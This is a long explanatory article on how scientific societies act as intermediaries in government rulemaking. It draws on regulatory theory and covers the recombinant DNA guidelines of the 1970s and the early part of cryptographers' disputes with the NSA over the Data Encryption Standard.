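# Scientific Societies as Intermediaries in AI Rulemaking

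## What scientific societies are and how they enter rulemaking

A scientific society is a membership body of researchers in one field, such as the American Society for Microbiology or, for computer scientists, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Scientific societies mostly publish journals, hold conferences and award prizes, which has little to do with government. But governments write rules for laboratories, medical devices, encryption and, more recently, artificial intelligence, and the officials who draft those rules often know less about the work than the people who do it. Since the 1970s, scientific societies and similar bodies have repeatedly acted as intermediaries, explaining the science to officials and the rules to researchers, and sometimes pressing for the rules their members preferred.

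Rulemaking is the process by which government agencies make binding rules. In a looser sense, it also includes writing the guidance, codes and technical standards that specify what laws require in practice. A statute may require only that a device be safe and effective. Someone then has to decide which tests show that, how many patients to test, and what to compare the device with. Outside experts can have considerable influence on these decisions.

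### Kinds of body

The members of a professional society practise an occupation, whether or not they also do research. The American College of Cardiology, for example, is a professional society for heart specialists. Such societies often set standards of practice, such as the training a doctor needs before performing a procedure, so their decisions can affect members even where no law applies.

A national academy is a body of elected scientists that advises government. Congress chartered the US National Academy of Sciences in 1863 to report on scientific questions when a government department asked. Its members elect new members, but its advice usually comes from expert committees that it appoints for one question at a time. Many committee members do not belong to the academy.

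Researchers who work on the same problems, read the same papers and meet at the same conferences form a research community, even if no organisation represents them. One example is AI safety researchers, who study how advanced AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. They work at universities, nonprofits, government institutes and AI companies, and no single organisation represents them all.

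The categories overlap. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), for example, publishes research, represents practising engineers and writes standards. Still, a society has members, officers and some procedure for adopting a position, so officials can at least ask how it reached that position. When a community has no organisation, officials hear from it through open letters, the few members they happen to know, and people who claim to speak for the rest.

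### Channels into the rules

In the United States, the most formal channel is notice and comment, the procedure that the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets for most binding agency rules.

1. Congress passes a statute and leaves the details to an agency.
2. The agency's staff draft a rule. They may first publish a request for information, and they often talk to companies, societies and other agencies.
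3. The agency publishes a notice of the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and cites its legal authority.
4. Anyone may send written comments, commonly for 30 to 60 days. Most agencies post them on a public website, regulations.gov.
5. The agency must consider the comments. It may then keep, change or drop the proposal.
6. It publishes the final rule with an explanation of its reasons, including its answers to the significant comments.
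7. Opponents whom the rule affects may sue. A court can strike the rule down if, for instance, the agency ignored an important objection in the record.

A society's comment can therefore persuade the agency, or it can put an objection on file that a judge will later expect the agency to have answered. Societies that wait for the notice are at a disadvantage, because staff have usually settled much of the rule by then.

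Researchers disagree about how often comments persuade agencies. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) review the earlier research in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, a study of the evidence that commenters cite in US proceedings on AI. The first studies found little sign that taking part gave businesses outsized influence. Later work by Yackee and colleagues, with more data, found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. In a survey by Topazian and co-workers, 115 former Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulators valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations, which scientific societies are well placed to supply. However, Love analysed 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two thirds of the agencies'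 citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend in court while keeping their freedom to decide. A citation to a society's comment in a final rule is therefore poor evidence that the society changed the rule.

An agency can also appoint outside experts to an advisory committee, which reviews evidence and makes recommendations, but the agency usually makes the decision. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires most such committees to meet in public and to have members whose points of view are fairly balanced. Societies may nominate candidates, but their members serve more often as individual experts than as the society's delegates.

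Technical standards enter the law by reference. A committee of engineers writes a standard, and an agency makes compliance with it a legal duty. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this with the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' boiler and pressure vessel code. The agency gains the engineers' knowledge and saves years of drafting, but it also hands much of that work to a private committee, some of whose members may work for the companies that will have to comply.

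Testimony before legislators follows looser rules. A society's president or a single researcher answers questions for an hour or two, and legislators don't have to respond to the arguments in writing.

Finally, researchers can set limits on their own work. A society can write a code of conduct, its journals can refuse certain papers, and scientists can agree to postpone a kind of experiment until they understand its dangers. In 2015 the American Psychological Association barred its members from taking part in national security interrogations. Such limits may prevent a government rule or give officials a first draft of one.

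### Intermediaries and networks of experts

Scholars of regulation call bodies in this middle position intermediaries. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) adds them to the usual two-party model, in which a regulator tries to change the behaviour of a target. An intermediary acts with the regulator, directly or indirectly, to affect the target. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, has too few inspectors to check food imports alone, so it enlists independent bodies to accredit private auditors. Regulators look to intermediaries for operational capacity (staff, and access to the people being regulated), expertise, independence, and legitimacy in the eyes of those affected. Independence is a matter of degree, since a body can be formally separate from an industry but still depend on its funding.

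Intermediaries also pass information back to the regulator. A society that collects its members' complaints about a rule can help the regulator by picking out the serious ones, but it can also add requests of its own. In *Enriching the RIT framework* (RIT stands for regulator, intermediary and target), Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal therefore stress the question of who selects the intermediary, and how.

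The model fits scientific societies imperfectly. It concentrates on what happens after a rule is adopted, such as interpretation, monitoring and enforcement, while societies also try to shape the rule beforehand. And a society's members are often the targets of the rule. When a government regulates experiments on microbes, the microbiologists who advise it are giving advice about their own laboratories. Abbott and his co-authors discuss a similar overlap in trade associations, which belong to the regulated firms but may develop some autonomy from them.

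A different line of work starts from what experts believe. Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members may come from several disciplines, but they share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, tests for what counts as valid knowledge, and a policy project. Their opportunity comes when officials face a problem they do not understand, often after a crisis, and ask for an interpretation. The experts supply one and suggest which options are workable. If members take posts inside agencies, their view can outlast the crisis.

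By this definition, a scientific society is rarely an epistemic community. Haas gives the example of economists, who as a whole are a profession with common training and methods but no common cause, whereas the Keynesians among them could form an epistemic community. He also distinguished epistemic communities from interest groups, because he expected members of an epistemic community, but not lobbyists, to withdraw from the debate if evidence undermined their beliefs about causes. In the management of whaling, for example, he distinguished cetologists, who study whales, from both the whaling industry's managers and the environmentalists who campaigned against whaling.

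Haas's idea concerns the influence of experts and does not assume that they are right. He observed that when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, politics tends to settle the matter more than technical merit does. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most of the research that followed dealt with groups of scientists and with single cases, which makes it hard to say when such networks fail.

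### Capture

The standing worry about outside expertise is that industry will supply it. Capture is the usual word, and people use it freely. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, proposed a strict definition: industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. To prove capture, in their view, a scholar has to do three things:

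- set out an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry meant to bring about the move, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

A rule that suits an industry is not enough to meet this test, because officials may have made a mistake, or the public and the industry may have wanted the same thing. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a chapter of the same book, Carpenter argues that generations of research have found correlations between agency decisions and industry wishes, but that few studies have ruled out such explanations. In a much-quoted letter of 1892, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because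 the commission that regulated the railroads could be made "of great use" to them. Later writers took the letter as proof that the railroads had captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it records a prediction by one man with a stake in the matter.

They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a wholly new policy and agency. Under weak capture, which they think is much more common, special interests reduce the benefits of regulation but the public still gains from it. Their definition names industry, but they accept that other interests, such as labour unions, could also distort a rule. A scientific society that wrote lax rules for its own members could be one such interest. By the same standard, industry money in a society's budget is a reason to look for capture but does not prove it.

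Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, described how a party can influence an agency without sympathetic officials. US law requires an agency to consider everything that commenters send, and places almost no limit on how much they send. A party with money and technical staff can therefore overwhelm an agency with letters, memoranda, data and petitions. Groups with fewer resources cannot keep up with the volume and drop out, so the agency hears mainly from those who remain. Wagner called this information capture and attributed it to "filter failure", the law's failure to make participants condense what they submit.

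Carpenter and Moss require intent for capture, whereas Wagner holds that information capture can happen even when the dominant parties are not trying to manipulate anything. Some of what she describes would therefore not count as capture under their definition. Her argument draws mainly on EPA rules for pollution and toxic substances, but she expects the problem wherever technical issues dominate. Her remedies include science advisory panels, which could widen an agency's attention beyond one set of interests. Scientific bodies might therefore serve as filters, provided the same companies do not also supply the panel's members.

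### Advocates, brokers and what makes advice usable

Experts independent of industry still have to decide how to use their authority. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguishes four roles. A reviewer in American Scientist explains them using Pielke's example of a visitor who wants to know where to eat. A pure scientist describes a healthy diet in general terms. A science arbiter answers the visitor's factual questions. An issue advocate steers the visitor to a favourite restaurant, and an honest broker gives information on all the restaurants.

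The last two roles matter most when the facts are uncertain and values conflict. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke writes that the issue advocate wants to reduce the scope of choice, often to one outcome, while the honest broker tries to expand or at least clarify it and leaves the choice to the decision maker. Pielke regards open advocacy as healthy in a democracy but objects to what he calls stealth advocacy, in which scientists push a policy while claiming only to report the science. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, an essay published by 4S, the Society for Social Studies of Science, adds that honest brokers are more often organisations than individuals, presumably because a committee can hold views that one person cannot. The distinction is hard to apply, because a committee that sets out four options has usually discarded others, and its members'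 views may have guided what it discarded.

Decision makers can also ignore good advice. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, studied water management in the United States, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries, and concluded that information influences decisions only if its audiences find it credible, relevant and legitimate. Credible information meets standards of scientific plausibility. Relevant information (their word is "salient") bears on a choice the decision maker faces and arrives in time. Legitimate information comes from a process that people regard as fair and respectful of their interests. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large scientific review, lacked relevance. The governments it was meant for had little interest in the questions its scientists asked, and largely ignored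 it. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, participants from developing countries questioned its legitimacy because so few of their own scientists took part.

These qualities can conflict. Scientists who exclude officials to protect their credibility may answer questions nobody in government is asking, but involving officials may lead critics to say that politics has tainted the science. The cases come from environmental and agricultural policy, so applying them to cryptography or AI rests on an assumption, though a reasonable one. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues similarly that even when an AI system performs well, the people subject to it may deny that anyone had the right to set its rules.

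### Four questions

Out of these ideas come four questions to ask of any body that takes part in rulemaking.

Expertise is specific, so a biologist who knows how a bacterium behaves in a flask may know little about how it would spread in a city. Haas cites an argument by the physicist Alvin Weinberg that specialists' influence often reaches beyond their formal training.

An account of who paid or employed a society's members has to cover the regulating agency as well as the industry, since a researcher who depends on government grants also has a financial stake.

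Others may have accepted the body's role because a statute gave it a place, because officials had no alternative, because it had a record of sound advice, or because opponents thought its procedure was fair. Agencies, companies, researchers and the public may each have had different reasons, and some may never have accepted it.

A position issued in the name of a society with tens of thousands of members may be the work of a dozen people on a policy committee. Outsiders can check how well these people represent the field in their views, employers, countries and disciplines, at least where the society publishes its membership figures or surveys its members.

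## Biologists and the recombinant DNA rules, 1971–1982

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to splice bacterial genes into SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His graduate student Janet Mertz wanted to test whether the virus's genes would multiply inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. She described the idea that June at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her instructor, the microbiologist Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. SV40 could make human cells in a dish look like tumour cells, and Pollack did not want its genes inside a bacterium that people carry. Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed the *E. coli* part of the work that autumn.

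Donald Fredrickson recounts these events in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). He directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, from 1975 to 1981. Few people knew more about what happened, but he was also defending his agency's rules.

Norton Zinder of Rockefeller University recalled that most of the early gene splicers had trained in biochemistry or molecular biology and did not know the usual ways to keep laboratory workers from catching infections (Peterson 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*). Researchers handled viruses on open benches and sucked up cultures by mouth through cotton-plugged pipettes.

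Splicing soon became much easier. In 1972 Herbert Boyer's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA and leaves "sticky" ends, so pieces from different sources will join. Boyer described its use in June 1973 at a Gordon Conference, an informal research meeting, in New Hampshire. Two participants asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, for time to discuss the hazards. The chairs found half an hour on the last morning, when many people had left. Those who remained voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee. Singer and Söll then wrote to everyone who had attended. Support for approaching the Academy was strong, but only a slim majority wanted to publish the request in *Science*.

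### The letter of 1974

The Academy asked Berg to take charge. In April 1974 he and six colleagues of his own choosing met for one day at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In a letter that appeared in July, they asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment:

- making new plasmids (small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another) that would give a strain antibiotic resistance or toxins it did not already have;
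- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

They advised colleagues to weigh carefully a much larger class of experiments, those that put animal DNA into bacteria. They also asked the NIH director to appoint an advisory committee to write guidelines, and proposed an international meeting for early 1975.

Philip Handler, the Academy's president, did not want the letter to look like a private note between scientists, so in late May, several weeks after the meeting, the group agreed to become a committee of the Academy. Stanley Cohen, a plasmid specialist at Stanford, had earlier asked to join the group, but Berg had turned him down. When Cohen learned that nobody at the meeting worked on plasmids, he threatened to write his own letter. Berg then let Cohen, Boyer and two other researchers sign, bringing the total to eleven signatures.

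Neither Berg's group nor the Academy could stop anyone's research, but scientists observed the pause. Britain's Medical Research Council in effect banned the same experiments, and the French body that reviewed research grants imposed a similar moratorium. One supplier sent enzymes to Singer's laboratory with a printed notice forbidding their use in the experiments Berg's group had warned against.

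### Asilomar, February 1975

The international meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in Pacific Grove, California. Berg took suggestions but settled the guest list himself. Peterson counts 83 molecular biologists from the United States, 50 from other countries, 16 journalists and 4 lawyers. Senior researchers came from General Electric, Merck, Roche and Searle, because the organisers expected industry, with its larger volumes, to create the greatest hazards. Nobody formally represented an organisation, but the American Society for Microbiology influenced one of the three working groups that drafted proposals. The group's chairman, Richard Novick, recruited the other members from the society's task force on naming plasmids.

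The organisers confined the discussion to laboratory hazards. David Baltimore of MIT told the participants at the start that they would not debate biological weapons or the wider social uses of the technique. The agenda also excluded the question of whether to do the research at all, which Science for the People, an organisation of politically radical scientists, wanted to discuss. The organisers had invited one of its members, the Harvard geneticist Jonathan Beckwith, but he could not come. They refused the postdoctoral researcher he suggested instead because they wanted senior people. On the third day participants received an open letter, which they never formally discussed, from nine of the group's members, all from Harvard, MIT and Boston University. The letter argued that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely on their own.

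Expertise was uneven even on the chosen subject. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in intestinal infections, asked the members of Novick's group to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that cause epidemics. They admitted sheepishly that they had too little experience.

Two ideas made agreement possible. Berg recalled that the debate shifted when someone suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and applying stricter precautions to the riskier ones, so that participants no longer had to choose between banning the research and leaving it unrestricted. Sydney Brenner, of the Medical Research Council's laboratory in Cambridge, England, argued for what he called biological containment, in which researchers would breed bacteria and viruses that could not survive if they escaped. The conference statement combined this approach with physical barriers in four levels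 of containment.

| Containment | Examples of experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no food or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not ordinarily exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
| Moderate | DNA from primates and uncharacterised DNA from other warm-blooded animals | Gloves, negative air pressure, host organisms that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
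| High | Some work with highly pathogenic organisms | Airlocks, showers, filtered or incinerated exhaust air, rigorously tested hosts |

Participants also agreed that nobody should yet do certain experiments, even in the best facilities then available.

On the last evening, a panel of lawyers explained what could happen if something went wrong. Roger Dworkin of Indiana University described liability suits and said the secretary of labor might end up with the final say over laboratory rules. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to act together. The organising committee spent the night writing a statement, and in the morning the participants had until noon to consider it. Berg hoped to avoid formal votes, but Brenner forced one on whether work should resume with safeguards, and nearly everyone agreed. As the lunch bell rang, Berg called for a show of hands on the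 whole text. Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing its wording. He and James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, were among the four or five people who voted against it. Anderson voted in favour because he had not had time to consider the issues and did not want to be wholly negative. The lopsided vote is therefore weak evidence that the participants agreed on the particular rules.

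### The NIH guidelines

The NIH Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee first met the day after the Asilomar conference and adopted the conference statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Nearly all the committee's early members were scientists, and its chairman was DeWitt Stetten, a deputy director of NIH. In the summer of 1975, while some of the more cautious members were absent, the committee drafted guidelines that many biologists thought were weaker than the Asilomar terms. Berg objected, and 48 biologists signed a letter of protest. A new subcommittee wrote a stricter version, and the committee approved strict guidelines in December.

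Stetten then telephoned Fredrickson with the news and came back crestfallen. "He wants to have a public hearing on them," he told the members, according to Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. NIH had no legal duty to hold one, and many scientists resented the idea. For the hearing, in February 1976, Fredrickson revived a dormant advisory committee whose 20 members included ethicists, students, a consumer advocate and a federal judge, but only four scientists familiar with molecular biology. NIH also invited groups such as Friends of the Earth and the Sierra Club. The changes that followed were mostly administrative, and the scientists' containment scheme survived.

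Fredrickson issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* gives the criteria for the biological levels. EK1 meant the ordinary laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, which is unlikely to colonise the human bowel. EK2 meant a K-12 strain altered so that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. For EK3, researchers also had to confirm the strain's safety by feeding it to animals.

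NIH had no statutory power to regulate anyone. It could set conditions only for its own staff and the people it funded, and the penalty for a breach was the loss of a grant. Other federal agencies soon agreed to apply the guidelines to research they funded, but companies that spent their own money could ignore them. Fredrickson preferred guidelines to regulations because NIH could revise them quickly as evidence came in. But the 1976 text contained no procedure for revision, and it stayed almost unchanged for two and a half years. Some scientists objected to the arrangement on principle. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff thought that an agency that funded most of the research should not regulate it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

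### Cambridge and the critics

On the day NIH issued its guidelines, residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, filled City Hall for a hearing that Mayor Alfred Vellucci had called on gene splicing at Harvard and MIT. In a press release quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, Vellucci warned that an extremely small organism could be as destructive as "a full scale monster". At the city council's request, both universities suspended work at the P3 level while a citizens' review board studied the matter. The board had eight members, according to Time's *Doomsday*, and most of them had no scientific role.

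In February 1977 the Cambridge city council overrode Vellucci and let the research resume. Its ordinance added some containment requirements and health monitoring, but *Time* judged the standards only slightly stricter than NIH's. The city ended up close to the experts' position after a mostly lay board spent months on a subject that the scientists had often argued was too technical for the public.

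Science for the People kept up its objections, arguing in *Dealing With Experts* that some experts' careers depended on exploiting discoveries quickly and that a belief in the value of new knowledge could make others too optimistic about the risks. Some members of the NIH committee were just as frank about the pressure to use the technique. Wallace Rowe, one of them, said of young molecular geneticists, "You're dead if you don't do it," in The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977). Ursula Goodenough, an associate professor of biology at Harvard, told the same paper that she had left the debate because "all of us were feeling very pressured". If she was typical, the public record understates how many biologists had doubts, but one student newspaper's report is not enough to establish how typical she was.

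### The bills of 1977 and 1978

Congress took up the research that the guidelines did not cover. In July 1976 Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits urged President Ford to extend the rules to all research, public and private. A committee of federal agencies later concluded that this would require a new law. Members introduced 12 bills in the Congress that began in January 1977.

Many researchers at first favoured federal legislation because they wanted one set of national rules, and Cambridge and other cities had begun to write their own. NIH officials wanted scientists to know what the bills contained, so on 23 February 1977 they invited leading scientists to read selected passages, including the heavy penalties. Fredrickson writes that an acrimonious forum at the National Academy two weeks later ended scientists' remaining indifference.

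Kennedy introduced the Carter administration's bill on 1 April and then rewrote it radically. His version would have created a national commission to set safety standards and license laboratories. The commission would have been independent of the Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW), NIH's parent department. The Senate committee argued in its report that HEW was the wrong regulator because NIH paid for so much of the work. The commission would also have had inspectors, and violators would have faced fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*.

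The best-organised opposition came from Harlyn Halvorson, a Brandeis University biologist and the immediate past president of the American Society for Microbiology. Fields, in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*, a report of August 1977 in the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, describes how he assembled what he called "an amazing coalition" of more than two dozen scientific groups. They included the Genetics Society of America and the Association of American Medical Colleges. Halvorson and others met Kennedy to press their case. They did not ask Congress to leave the subject alone. They wanted a law that would:

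- keep authority in HEW and let its secretary change the standards as knowledge grew;
- give much of the supervision to local biohazard committees;
- give researchers substantial representation on those committees.

Halvorson said that a House subcommittee's bill met most of these demands. He objected that Kennedy's bill would create an expensive bureaucracy and exaggerated the danger. He said that in four years of experiments, inserting foreign DNA had either reduced bacteria's ability to cause disease or left it unchanged. Scientists also opposed fines and thought losing a licence was punishment enough.

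Halvorson also complained that the bill would "delegate too much authority to lay people". Non-biologists would hold six of the eleven seats on the national commission, although these could be physicians or physicists. His complaint was weaker for the local committees, where non-biologists from outside the institution would hold one third of the seats. Researchers or other employees would hold another third, and the institution could give the rest to anyone.

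The number of scientists Halvorson spoke for is uncertain. Fields reports that the groups' leaders had endorsed the principles, but that the full membership had done so only "in some cases". Many societies had no national office, so word reached members slowly. Halvorson said that members were outraged once someone explained the bill to them, but this does not show that they were consulted beforehand.

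Universities lobbied separately, above all for pre-emption, a clause that would stop states and cities from imposing stricter rules without good reason. Harvard, which had just been through the Cambridge moratorium, hired a registered lobbyist, drafted its own bill and joined other universities in a group called "Friends of DNA", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Playing to Win*. When a House bill with a pre-emption clause appeared, one congressional aide called it "the Harvard bill in dressed-up form", and another described the university's lobbying as "extraordinarily aggressive". Commercial interests had begun to matter as well. In *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker* (1977), a university patent official preferred HEW to Kennedy's commission because he expected it to treat the "proprietary aspects" of his programmes properly, and he offered to do some lobbying.

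Kennedy also lost support among people who had first raised the alarm. In 1977, Sullivan reported in *Legislative the Laboratories* that new findings had convinced a number of them that the research was safe, and that they were now working to block the strictest provisions. Kennedy dropped his own bill in late September.

The case for a law remained, partly because scientists had broken the existing rules. UCSF researchers had cloned the insulin gene in a plasmid that NIH had not certified. They destroyed the clones and started again with another plasmid, but NIH learned of the breach only when a journalist called. Senator Adlai Stevenson III questioned the researchers and Fredrickson about it at a hearing in November 1977.

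Early in 1978 the leaders of the House health subcommittee and its parent committee proposed a simpler bill. According to Zimmerman's congressional staff paper, *The Recombinant DNA Act*, the bill would have applied NIH's containment rules to everyone for two years, with inspections, court injunctions and civil fines of $5,000. A city or state could have set stricter rules only if it showed the extra protection was necessary for health or the environment. Fredrickson personally endorsed the bill. Universities lobbied for stronger pre-emption and environmental groups lobbied against it, and the bill never became law.

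Participants disagreed about why the bills failed. Fredrickson wrote that legislators became less enthusiastic after strong appeals from scientists and their organisations. Burke Zimmerman, who worked for the House subcommittee, blamed inertia and the many amendments on procedural details. He added that the most vocal scientists had misunderstood administrative law, since none of the bills would have replaced NIH's safety standards with others. Both accounts are plausible, but for different bills. The societies' campaign probably did much to defeat Kennedy's commission. It explains less about the failure of the milder House bills, which Halvorson and the universities could largely accept. Those bills were caught in the dispute over pre-emption as the danger was coming to seem smaller.

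The lobbying is hard to call capture in Carpenter and Moss's strict sense, because the evidence increasingly supported the scientists' position on safety and the public may have lost little when the bills failed.

### Relaxation

In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review what was known about the bacteria used in the research. The risk of K-12 becoming a dangerous gut pathogen no longer looked serious. The NIH committee proposed a complete rewrite of the guidelines that September, but approval took more than a year. Environmentalists demanded more procedural steps, and the staff of Joseph Califano, the HEW secretary, reviewed the draft closely. Friends of the Earth had sued to stop all recombinant research. After another hearing and 170 letters, the new guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979.

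The revised guidelines exempted many experiments, lowered containment for others and returned much of the responsibility to research institutions. They also added a procedure for future revisions. Califano enlarged the advisory committee to 25 members, about a third of them non-scientists, and took over their appointment from the NIH director. Fredrickson had feared that lay members would not follow the science, but he later changed his mind when he saw that their presence under a new chairman, the former congressman Ray Thornton, eased the political tension.

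As a partial substitute for a law, Califano also had the Food and Drug Administration announce that it would approve products made with recombinant DNA only if their makers had followed the NIH guidelines. Genentech, Eli Lilly and other companies voluntarily sent plans for large-scale production to the NIH committee.

By 1980 some organisers of Asilomar wanted to turn the guidelines into a voluntary code and abolish the committee they had asked for. Fredrickson and Thornton relaxed the rules further but kept the committee. By about 1982 local institutions handled the little oversight that remained.

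### Self-government or exclusion?

Scientists have often held up Asilomar as a model, and later organisers returned to the site for a meeting on AI in 2017 and an anniversary conference in 2025. Its admirers say that researchers noticed a possible danger before anyone was harmed, stopped work, agreed on precautions and loosened them as they learned more. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the NIH committee, defends this view in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. He estimates that the caution delayed the field by two or three years at most. Berg was less sure during the controversy. In a March 1977 television interview quoted in Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), he said that speaking out had been right "in that time and place" but that he did not know whether he would do it again.

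The historian Sheldon Krimsky, whose criticisms Fredrickson lists, objected to how the organisers chose participants, limited the discussion and handled dissent, and to the absence of the public. The conference record supports most of these criticisms. They apply less to what came later, but the scientists deserve only part of the credit. Fredrickson insisted on a public hearing against the wishes of many of them, Cambridge appointed its own board, and Califano put lay members on the committee. The researchers wrote the technical rules, but they did not govern themselves entirely, because NIH's control of grants gave them a strong reason to obey.

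Critics also say the conference was meant to keep Congress out. Peterson lends this some support, writing that the leading researchers feared sweeping restrictions that would be hard to reverse. But Asilomar also drew newspapers' and politicians' attention to the issue, and 12 bills followed. Those bills may have failed partly because legislators could leave the existing guidelines in place instead.

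Fredrickson rightly declines to judge the conference by the safety record since then or by the later medical benefits, because nobody at Asilomar could have known about either. That rules out defending the scientists on the grounds that no recombinant experiment has set off an epidemic.

The narrow guest list did measurable harm within a few years, much of it to researchers. Fredrickson wrote in 1979 that the drafting of the guidelines had especially lacked advice from experts on infection, who understood how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic. With more of them involved, the first rules might well have been looser. Krimsky suggested that the organisers could have asked health organisations in infectious disease and medical microbiology for nominations, and approached environmental and occupational health groups too, but he admitted that they might then have lost control of the issues.

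## Cryptographers, engineering societies and the NSA, 1975–1982

The biologists had warned about their own experiments, but in cryptography, the making of codes, the warning came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which would not give its full reasons. Most researchers saw little danger in publishing. The NSA intercepts and deciphers foreign communications and protects the US government's own. Until the 1970s it had few rivals at home, because hardly anyone outside government needed advanced codes. Then banks and other businesses began to move money and store records by computer, and engineers, mathematicians and computer scientists at universities began to study cryptography.

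### Why open research alarmed the NSA

In ordinary encryption, the sender and the receiver need the same secret key, which has to be delivered beforehand. In November 1976 Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, and his student Whitfield Diffie described a way to avoid this in an IEEE journal. In public-key cryptography, each user publishes one key and keeps a related one private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT devised a practical system, RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. They offered their report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people asked for it, according to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014).

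Wallerstein (1982) sets out the government's concerns in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, an appendix to a National Academy of Sciences report. Foreign governments might adopt published codes that the NSA could not easily break, or learn that their existing codes were weak and replace them. Published work might also help others break American codes. Code machines stay in service for decades, so a discovery could endanger equipment designed long before it. Some US machines in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was working on others meant to last until 2030. According to an internal NSA history, since declassified, government cryptologists had also found the RSA method five years before the MIT group and still regarded it as secret.

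Secrecy was also risky. In a 1977 memo, Hellman argued that poor commercial encryption "poses an internal national security threat" because businesses increasingly depended on computers. Wallerstein also accepted that too much secrecy could leave the economy open to fraud and sabotage.

The NSA first tried to influence the work through research funding. In April 1977 two of its officials visited the National Science Foundation (NSF), which paid for much of the university research, and suggested that a presidential directive gave the NSA "control" over cryptography. NSF staff had checked two years earlier and found no such directive for research. The House Committee on Government Operations, in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), also found no law, policy or regulation that supported the claim. The NSF agreed only to let NSA staff review the technical quality of grant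 proposals. In August 1980, however, the NSF told Adleman that it would not fund parts of his proposal because the NSA wanted to fund them itself. Adleman refused NSA money, fearing that the agency might classify his results, and the NSF gave him a grant that December.

### The Data Encryption Standard

The National Bureau of Standards wanted a single encryption method for the government's unclassified computer data. It asked for proposals in 1973 and 1974, chose a design from IBM and had the NSA help evaluate it. The result, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), became official in July 1977.

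The Data Encryption Standard's key was a string of 56 binary digits, or bits. An attacker with no better method can try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the work. A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶ possible values, about 72 quadrillion, and a 64-bit key has 256 times as many. Hellman and Diffie campaigned for a stronger standard.

The two sides' estimates of the danger differed widely. At a workshop in August 1976, Bureau officials said that their existing machines would need 17,000 years to try every key. The critics were thinking of a machine built for the purpose. Most of those present thought that it would cost $10–12 million, take two to ten years to build and then need six months to ten years to try every key. One scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported these estimates in *Involvement of NSA in the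 Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978).

The critics also suspected that the NSA had hidden a "trapdoor" in the design that would let it read messages at will. They had no way to check, because IBM would not release all of its design criteria. IBM said its work with the NSA had turned up sensitive information that the agency had asked it not to discuss in public.

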